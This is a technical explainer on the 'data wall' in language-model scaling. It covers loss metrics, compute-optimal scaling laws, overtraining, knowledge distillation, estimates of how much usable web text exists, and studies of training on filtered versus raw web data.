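# The data wall: whether distillation and other data-efficient methods can extend scaling when human text runs out

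## How language models scale, and what distillation is

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text. For several years, the most dependable way to get a better model was to enlarge the network and the body of writing together. But public human-written text is finite and grows slowly. Researchers call the point at which training would need more unique text than exists the data wall. One proposed way past it is distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's predictions as well as from the text itself.

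### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Trillions of such steps produce a base model, which later stages of training turn into a chatbot or an agent.

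The model's score is called the loss, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, then gives "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 0.69, and the loss is their average, 1.30. A perfect forecast would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Its exponential is the perplexity, here about 3.7, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens.

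Different models split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the model's total surprise, in bits, by the length of the raw text in bytes. The three predictions above total 5.6 bits of surprise over 22 bytes, or about 0.26 bits per byte. Real text is harder to predict. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) reports 0.80 bits per byte on English news from 2026 for a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters, and 0.60 for one with 14 billion. The compression program gzip compressed the same text to 3.03 bits per byte.

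Small differences in loss can mean large differences in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI developers and published the company's record, measured on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, according to OpenAI figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

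The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that perplexity covers only pretraining, so it misses at least half of what makes current models capable, and that scores shift with the tokenizer and the dataset. It is still the natural measure for the data wall, because pretraining is the stage that consumes the text.

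### The compute-optimal law

In 2020 the standard advice was to spend extra computing power mostly on bigger networks. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with one formula:

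L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text. These terms shrink as N and D grow, but slowly, because their exponents are near a third. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so if C is fixed, doubling N halves D. The compute-optimal split between N and D gives the lowest loss for a given C. At that split, a small percentage increase in N would cut the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in D. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of C.

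The constants the team published in 2022 were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had added further error. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 2022 team's other two methods. The corrected fit, L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, gives about 20, which agrees with both.

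DeepMind tested this trade by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's penalties are 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text, or 0.18 in total. Chinchilla's are 0.08 each, or 0.16 in total. Chinchilla also scored higher on a broad exam of academic subjects, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

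At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion training tokens, and training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Hoffmann and colleagues' table has almost the same figures (21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10^26 operations), and lists 216 trillion tokens for ten trillion parameters. Many recent models are not dense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the total parameter count can be ten times the number the model uses for each token. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter therefore does not apply directly to such a model's total parameter count.

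The formula also shows what a data wall would do. Suppose a developer has only 20 trillion tokens. At a trillion parameters, the two penalties are about 0.03 each. A network ten times larger would halve the size penalty, but the text penalty would stay at 0.03 however much compute the developer used. This argument has an important gap, though, because every run used to fit the formula made less than one full pass through its text, so D counts both tokens read and unique tokens. The formula therefore can't be used to predict the value of a second reading, or the effect of training on a target other than the bare next token.

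The benefit of a data-efficient training method can be roughly converted into time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that compute spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows about 3%. If the compute-optimal amount of training text grows as the square root of compute, it doubles every year. A training method's data multiplier is how many times more unique text an ordinary recipe would need to match it. A multiplier of two therefore covers about one year of growth in demand, and a multiplier of four covers about two years.

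### Why developers now overtrain

The figure of 20 minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, and training is only part of the bill. Producing a token also costs about two operations per parameter, every time anyone uses the model. A company that expects heavy use therefore prefers a smaller network that has read far more text than the compute-optimal amount. This is overtraining. Van Duijn and colleagues give the ratios for several well-known models:

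| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-1 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1.0 trillion | about 143 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | about 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 |

At the compute-optimal ratio, the last model in the table would have needed 160 billion tokens. Meta trained it on 94 times that, nearly as much text as the trillion-parameter model in the worked case. In the corrected formula, the extra text cuts the text penalty from 0.17 to 0.03 and leaves the size penalty at 0.17. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models for *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that formulas fitted at ordinary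 ratios overstate the benefit of tokens at such extremes, so the real gain is probably smaller than the formula predicts. They estimate that overtraining becomes worthwhile at around a billion requests.

Newer ways of using models strengthen the incentive. For hard problems, developers often have a model attempt an answer many times and keep a correct one if any appears. Suppose a small model solves a problem 30% of the time and a model twice its size solves it 40% of the time. For the same money, the small one gets four attempts and the large one two, so their chances of at least one success are 76% and 64%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the scaling formula and fits it to 106 models. It finds that the best model for a given total budget is much smaller, and trained on much more text per parameter, than the 2022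 rule implies. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to the largest systems is an extrapolation, but it is clear enough that making models cheaper to use calls for more text per parameter.

### What distillation is

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from targets supplied by another (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists such precursors, including a 2006 paper on model compression. Hinton and colleagues wanted to transfer the ability of a large, slow system to a small, fast one. They noticed that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, a classifier might give a picture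 of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of it being a carrot. An ordinary training label contains only "BMW", while the teacher's probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues called soft targets, also show which wrong answers are more likely.

For language models, the difference is easiest to see with a vocabulary of three words. In this example, the first word is the true next word, the teacher's probabilities are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the student's are q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

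Ordinary loss = −ln q(true word) = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69

Distillation loss = −Σ p(word) × ln q(word) = 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.94

The larger number does not mean that the student does worse under distillation. The ordinary loss can fall to zero, while the distillation loss bottoms out at about 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. What matters for learning is how each loss moves the student. A training step changes the raw score behind each word, its logit, in proportion to the target probability minus the student's:

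| | Word 1 (true) | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Push on the logit, ordinary | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Teacher's target | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Push on the logit, distillation | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Ordinary training lowers the second word's probability just because the word did not occur this time. Distillation leaves that probability alone, since the teacher rates the word a reasonable continuation, and corrects only the third word's. The student gets a less noisy signal from the same passage, which is why Hinton and colleagues expected that students could often learn from much less data than their teachers had needed.

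Two refinements are common. Hinton and colleagues divided all logits by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 flattens the teacher's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives unlikely answers more weight. Developers can also train on a weighted mixture of the two losses. Neither refinement seems to matter much for pretraining language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1 and did about as well with the teacher's targets alone as with a mixture. The paper also gives a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and its teacher's loss.

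The 2015 experiments were small by present standards. On images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another run, the team removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single offset in the student's output, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. For speech recognition, they trained ten networks on the same recordings and averaged their predictions (an ensemble). One network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly and the ensemble classified 61.1%, while a single student trained on the ensemble's predictions reached 60.8%.

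"Distillation" now refers to several procedures. In logit distillation, the kind in the worked example, the student reads existing text and learns to match the teacher's full distribution at every position. This gives the student richer targets but no new text, and it requires access to the teacher's probabilities. In sequence distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it with the ordinary loss. The three-word teacher would write the first word six times in ten, the second three times and the third once. The student's average loss would again be 0.94, but each example would contain only the one word drawn. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same size and design, as when Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter student on the predictions of a 300-million-parameter teacher. The targets may be probabilities or text.

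Synthetic text is a broader category that covers any training text written by a model. It includes the output of sequence distillation, but also web pages that a model has rewritten as questions and answers, and programs that a model has written and that are then filtered by running them. In the last two cases, the useful information may come from the source page or the filtering, so the model that writes the text need not be better than the model being trained.

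### Four views of the data wall

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about how much the wall matters, largely because they start from different questions.

- Scarce text will slow scaling. When does the demand for unique tokens overtake the stock of public human-written text?
- Much of the web's text is still unused. How much usable text do developers throw away or never collect?
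- Models can write new training text. How far can synthetic text stand in for human text?
- Progress no longer depends on new text. How much of the improvement in recent models came from something other than more unique tokens?

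## The case that scarce text will slow scaling

Demand for training text doubles about every year, while the public web grows by a few percent, so even an enormous stock of text lasts only a few more doublings. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk later claimed that AI training had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* recounts and disputes both remarks. The most careful estimates behind the worry come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI.

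### How much text there is

Nobody can list every page on the web, so the team started from the size of Google's search index. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 200 million results, the index holds about 200 billion pages. The 100 words gave scattered answers, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes:

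250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

When the team varied each input over its plausible range, the median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise poor. Villalobos and colleagues cite one experiment in which filtering removed about 30% of a web dataset, and models trained on the rest beat models trained on hand-picked collections. In another, models did best when trained on a tenth of the original crawl. The team concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They also estimated that training on the same text repeatedly is like having two to five times as much of it. Multiplying 510 trillion tokens by the geometric means of these two ranges, 0.2 and 3.2, gives about 330 trillion. This is close to their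 published figure of about 300 trillion, which has a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 300 trillion token figure already includes the gain from training on the same text several times. The amount of unique usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens, so multiplying 300 trillion by the gain from repetition counts that gain twice.

As a check, the team also estimated the stock of text from how much internet users upload. They uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that amount by the number of users in each year and adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens. This total is an upper bound because it includes text on closed platforms that search engines cannot reach.

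The growth rate of the web is less certain. Google's index has stayed roughly constant for a decade, the average page grows by 2% to 4% a year, and between 2% and 16% of links break each year. The team estimated growth at 0% to 10% a year. Even 20% a year for ten years would produce only about 2.5 times as much text as 10% would, enough to meet demand for roughly one more year. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

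### Turning text into years

The team projected demand in two ways and averaged the results. One projection extrapolates from about 80 language models, whose training sets grew 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from projected computing power and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so a run on D tokens takes C = 0.3D² operations. The combined projection reaches the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, some 400 times as many as the trillion-parameter run worked out earlier.

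The exchange rate between text and time follows from the yearly doubling of demand. A data multiplier of m covers

t = log₂(m) years

The doubling assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the growth at 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Allowing for 3% annual growth in web text lengthens each doubling from 12 months to about 12.5, a negligible difference.

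Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The stock of 300 trillion is 20 times larger, or about 4.3 doublings. If training data doubles every year, the stock would again run out in 2028. Without counting repeated use of the same text, the stock is about 6.7 times larger, and unique text would run short after 2.7 years, around the start of 2027.

The number of years each multiplier covers depends on how fast compute grows. The table gives that number at four rates of growth in demand.

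| Data multiplier | Demand grows 2.4x a year (past dataset trend) | 2x a year (compute grows 4x) | 1.7x a year (compute grows 3x) | 1.2x a year (compute grows 1.5x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 14.8 |

Recent spending fits the middle columns. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though that money also pays for running models and for later stages of training. The last column is close to the forecast in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029, about when natural text runs out. Each doubling of useful text would then last more than three years, but only because scaling had already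 slowed for another reason.

### Overtraining brings the date forward

These projections assume compute-optimal training, which few developers now practise. Overtraining by a factor of k, which means using k times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute, requires √k times as much text. Fivefold overtraining requires 2.2 times as much, which brings forward the date when demand exceeds the supply of text by about a year, to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much and brings the date forward by about three years, to 2025. After this one-time increase, demand doubles at the same pace as before.

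Hundredfold overtraining is plausible. Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3 model by nearly that much, and Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the most advanced models are up to 100 times overtrained. A run of 10^27 operations needs about 58 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio, but about 580 trillion at 100 times that ratio, which is nearly twice the estimated stock. If the leading laboratories train their largest models this way, they have either passed the wall already or found something to add to public human text.

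A developer who reaches the wall can also spend new compute on training a larger network on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this "undertraining" could deliver the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before performance levels off. The corrected scaling formula gives a similar estimate. With 300 trillion tokens, the text penalty is about 0.010, and a compute-optimal run with unlimited text would need roughly 60 to 80 times more compute to bring the sum of its two penalties down to that level. The resulting model would be very large and expensive to use.

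The ceiling may be lower, because the formula just adds the two penalties together. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, with many passes over the data. The formula predicts that a shortage of text raises the loss of large and small models equally, but in these runs it raised the loss of the large models more. These are tiny models, and nobody has published the same experiment near the scale at which human text would run out, but the result suggests that enlarging the network is a weaker substitute for text than the formula implies.

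### How the forecast stands in 2026

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens is now more than two years old, but researchers still use it. Xu and colleagues cite it to support their premise that compute is outgrowing text, as does *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). None of the scaling studies that Epoch AI lists from April to November 2026 is a new count of text. They deal with chips, spending, data centres and robots.

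Estimates of demand are easier to update because some developers publish the size of their training runs. The figures below come from the technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026), and *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of training-set sizes. The Llama 3 figure is the one Villalobos and colleagues use.

| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
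|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 14 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | 2026 | 23.5 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

If demand had doubled every year from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, it would have reached 30 trillion in 2025 and 60 trillion in 2026. The largest published run of 2025 was above that curve, but the largest 2026 run in the table, DeepSeek's at 33 trillion, is at little more than half of it. *GLM-5* reports 28.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text, up from 23 trillion for the previous model. Still, published runs appear to be growing more slowly than the forecast. If demand doubles every year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, it will reach the stock, which is 9 times larger, in about 3.2 years,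 which moves the date to 2029.

This plateau could be an early sign of the wall, with good text already hard to find, but the reports offer only weak support for that. DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and trained its larger model on 33 trillion, so it used the text about once. A developer that had run out of new text would be reusing what it had. LLaDA MoE v2 was trained on some text twice, but only on a curated set of one trillion tokens near the end of training.

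Limited compute explains the plateau at least as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took only about 10^25 operations, roughly a twelfth of the compute in the trillion-parameter example. Its corpus was large for that budget. It trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, and a compute-optimal dense model with the same budget would have needed fewer than 6 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute per token, so they use up text faster than their compute budgets suggest. None of these figures covers the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, where the data wall should appear first.

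### What better text has been worth

How much a shortage of text would matter depends on how much text has contributed to progress, which Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Han tried to measure. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a crawl of the whole web that a trained classifier had filtered. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora with different amounts of compute, up to 10^19 operations.

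The comparison used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever corpus most resembled it. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one raised scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and the change of recipe as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

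This is good evidence that data work drove much of the progress in small models, but the gain came from selecting better text, not from having more of it. A compute-optimal run of 10^19 operations trains on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 corpus contained, so none of the corpora should have run out. Developers have found large improvements without a larger stock of text, but Patel and Han point out that one can only curate a fixed stock so far.

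Another problem is that the runs used about ten million times less compute than the trillion-parameter example. Small models gain most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, given enough compute, models trained on unfiltered text overtake those trained on filtered text. Patel and Han also credit model research with making very large training runs possible, a benefit their measure misses.

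They did not test whether synthetic text can enlarge a corpus without harming the model. If the benefits of synthetic text are limited, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no active reason to think so. Their experiment therefore supports the premise that data matters a great deal, but does not show whether the supply will run out.

### Publishers that block crawlers

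The supply of usable text can also shrink. *The AI revolution is running out of data* (Nicola Jones, Nature, December 2024) describes the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of the best and most heavily used web sources in three cleaned datasets. The share of tokens from those sources that sites had placed off limits to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Newspapers have also gone to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital sued them in April 2024.

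By the exchange rate, losing a fifth to a third of all usable text brings the wall forward by only four to seven months, and sites would have to withdraw 90% of it to move the wall up by 3.3 years. But a count of tokens understates the loss, because the closures are concentrated in the best text, which filters would have kept. The closures also affect new writing most, since developers keep the copies they already have. Sites that close now are therefore cutting off the few percent by which the stock was expected to grow.

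### Earlier forecasts slipped

The obvious objection is that the forecast date has already moved. In 2022 the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, according to its own account, though PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives that forecast as 2026. The group later moved the date to 2028 and raised its estimate of the stock from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, because of two findings. Carefully filtered web pages proved as good as books and papers, which multiplied the stock by about five. Models also proved able to learn from several passes over the same text, which multiplied it by another two to five.

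That record is a reason to distrust the exact year, but it supports the underlying argument, because a 30-fold increase in the estimated stock delayed the projected date by only four years. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold increase adds only around three. Revisions of that size would have to keep coming to remove the problem, and the room for them is limited. If developers could use every token on the web, including closed platforms, with no loss from poor quality and the same adjustment for training on text more than once, the stock would be about 10,000 trillion tokens. That is 33 times the present estimate, and it would last until about 2033.

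Developers are unlikely to get much private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that using all this text would delay the data wall by about a year and a half. But training on it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and the text is split among competing companies.

Images, video and audio could add more data. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens for text and these other media combined. Compared with 300 trillion tokens, that would add between five months and six years, assuming that a second of video teaches a language model as much as the equivalent number of words.

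The weaker part of the argument is its projected growth in demand for text. A compute-optimal run on 10,000 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^31 operations, roughly 600 times as many as a run that would exhaust the present estimate of the text stock. Chips, electricity or money may well run short and stop scaling before text does. The nearer date for running out of text, around 2028 or 2029, does not depend on such extreme growth.

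Even there, Villalobos and colleagues expect progress to continue. They expect developers to spend far more on synthetic text, other kinds of data and data-efficient training as text becomes scarce, and those efforts to succeed. They forecast the date by which one of these approaches has to work.

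## The case that much of the web's text is still unused

The 2028 forecast depends on how much of the web developers can train on, and standard pipelines discard most of it. DCLM, an open project for comparing training datasets, extracted 240 trillion tokens from every Common Crawl archive before 2023. Its filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion, or 1.6% of that. The argument is that filtering causes much of the scarcity. NVIDIA, which also publishes training datasets, says such filters remove up to 90% of the content and leave too little for a 15-trillion-token training run.

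A pipeline starts from a page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, and extracts the readable text. Hand-written rules then drop pages that look wrong, such as those that repeat the same line dozens of times. A small classifier scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble text its builders consider good, and another program deletes duplicates. Strict filtering made sense when developers had far more text than compute, because if they could train on only 1% of the pool, they should use the best 1%. Developers who can train on half of the pool need a much less strict filter.

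### Looser filters

In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), NVIDIA loosened the filters used to select web pages. It combined several classifiers, which together recognise more kinds of good page than one does, and switched off the hand-written rules for pages that scored well. The resulting dataset was four times the size of DCLM's at similar quality, judged by the exam scores of 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. NVIDIA then trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by five points on a broad academic exam, but by only half a point on average across ten tasks. Nemotron-CC also contains synthetic text, so looser filters explain only part of the improvement.

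Some newer projects include lower-quality text. The *K2-Horizon* project (2026), which produced a family of open models, scored 6.75 trillion web tokens with three classifiers and ranked each page by its best score. The medium tier holds 3.3 trillion tokens, nearly half of the total, and one of the project's training subsets includes it.

Others prefer to train on their best text more than once. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open model Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique. On average, it trained on its English web text 1.5 times and on its code and scientific text more than twice. Its developers kept only 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text, although Common Crawl could have supplied many more. They evidently expected repeating good pages to help more than adding poor ones, and at current training budgets they may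 well be right.

### Training with no filter

Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford took the argument to its limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and removed the filters altogether. They asked what loss a body of text D can yield when compute is no object:

L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and all lengths of training N

Nobody can run that search on 240 trillion tokens, so the team drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool and trained dense models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often with many passes over the same text. They measured loss on three cleaner collections (filtered web pages, educational pages and model-written articles), so the test did not favour raw text. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions.

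| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
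| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a quality classifier rates well | 2.1% | 14 million |

With the 15-million-parameter model, the raw text never caught up with the four larger filtered sets, even after 100 billion training tokens, which is about 150 passes over the sample and more than 6,000 tokens per parameter. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the raw text did worse at first but then overtook all five filtered versions, and it did so earlier in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on raw text.

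DCLM-Baseline still did worse than the raw text when the team gave it 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, so having only 14 million tokens at first does not fully explain the gap. Scores on simple question-answering tests were noisier but followed the same pattern.

They then added junk to see how much a model could tolerate. Some of it was random strings built from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words, and some was further Common Crawl pages with their words in random order. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, models trained with random strings did nearly as well as those trained without them. Shuffled pages helped at every dose up to several times the size of the original sample, though at eight times its size the model had not caught up by the end of training. The authors suggest that a shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model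 can learn, for example, that "France" and "Paris" are related. The gain disappears for the first word of a document, where the model cannot yet tell whether the page is shuffled.

A simplified setting in the paper shows why model size matters. Suppose a model can store r patterns, and the text contains several unrelated patterns of different strengths. The model does best by storing the r strongest, and its avoidable error is the sum of the squares of the strengths it leaves out. For example, suppose the junk has strength 3 and two useful patterns have strengths 2 and 1.

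- With r = 1, the model stores the junk, and the error is 2² + 1² = 5.
- With r = 2, the error is 1² = 1.
- With r = 3, the error is zero, and the junk costs nothing.

With the junk filtered out, r = 2 is enough. Filtering therefore saves capacity, which is scarce in a small model but not in a large one. The proof covers a linear model with two layers of weights, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible.

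Text that is false, as opposed to merely poor, is a different problem, since a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. The paper derives a condition for when a filter helps:

gain = −ln(P + (1 − P) × w/c)

Here P is the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, w is the share of wrong text that the filter keeps, and c is the share of right text that it keeps. The filter lowers the loss only if w is smaller than c. If P is 0.9 and the filter keeps 20% of the wrong text, keeping 40% of the right text lowers the loss by 0.05, while keeping 10% raises it by 0.10.

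To estimate P, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and used a language model to judge whether they supported or contradicted the right answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it, so P is about 0.92. Even a perfect filter could therefore lower the loss on such questions by only 0.08. Contradicting pages were even rarer in astronomy, biology and world religions. The team chose these subjects because their unusual keywords make searching easy, and P could be lower for subjects that attract more misinformation.

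### When raw text would win at full scale

However, the advantage of raw text takes longer to appear as the pool grows. With a billion-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. So a pool 15 times larger needed roughly 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but never on the largest. Only a bigger model reduces the number of passes raw text needs to overtake RefinedWeb.

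The team fitted this pattern in two ways, once holding training at 600 tokens per parameter (about DeepSeek-V4's ratio) and once holding it at four passes over the pool. In both fits, the full 240 trillion tokens start to beat RefinedWeb near 10^30 operations. With that much compute, the first fit implies a dense model of about 17 trillion parameters that reads the pool some 42 times, and the second implies one of about 170 trillion parameters. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token.

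The largest known training run is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, puts at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. The crossing point, about 10^30, is roughly 1,060 times higher. At the 4.3-fold yearly growth in the same database, or the fivefold growth that Epoch AI gives for leading language models, the largest runs would reach it in the first half of 2031. That date is probably too early, because the estimates in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* include fine-tuning, while the crossing point refers to pretraining. If half of Astra's compute went to later stages, the date would be about half a year later. If growth in compute falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2028, as the slowdown forecast roughly implies, the crossing would come in the late 2030s.

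So the whole pool would become the best training set two or three years after the forecast date of the wall, if compute keeps growing. Developers could use some of it sooner, since looser filters should gradually replace moderately strict ones. But the 10^30 figure is fragile. It is extrapolated from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, and it comes from comparing raw text only with RefinedWeb.

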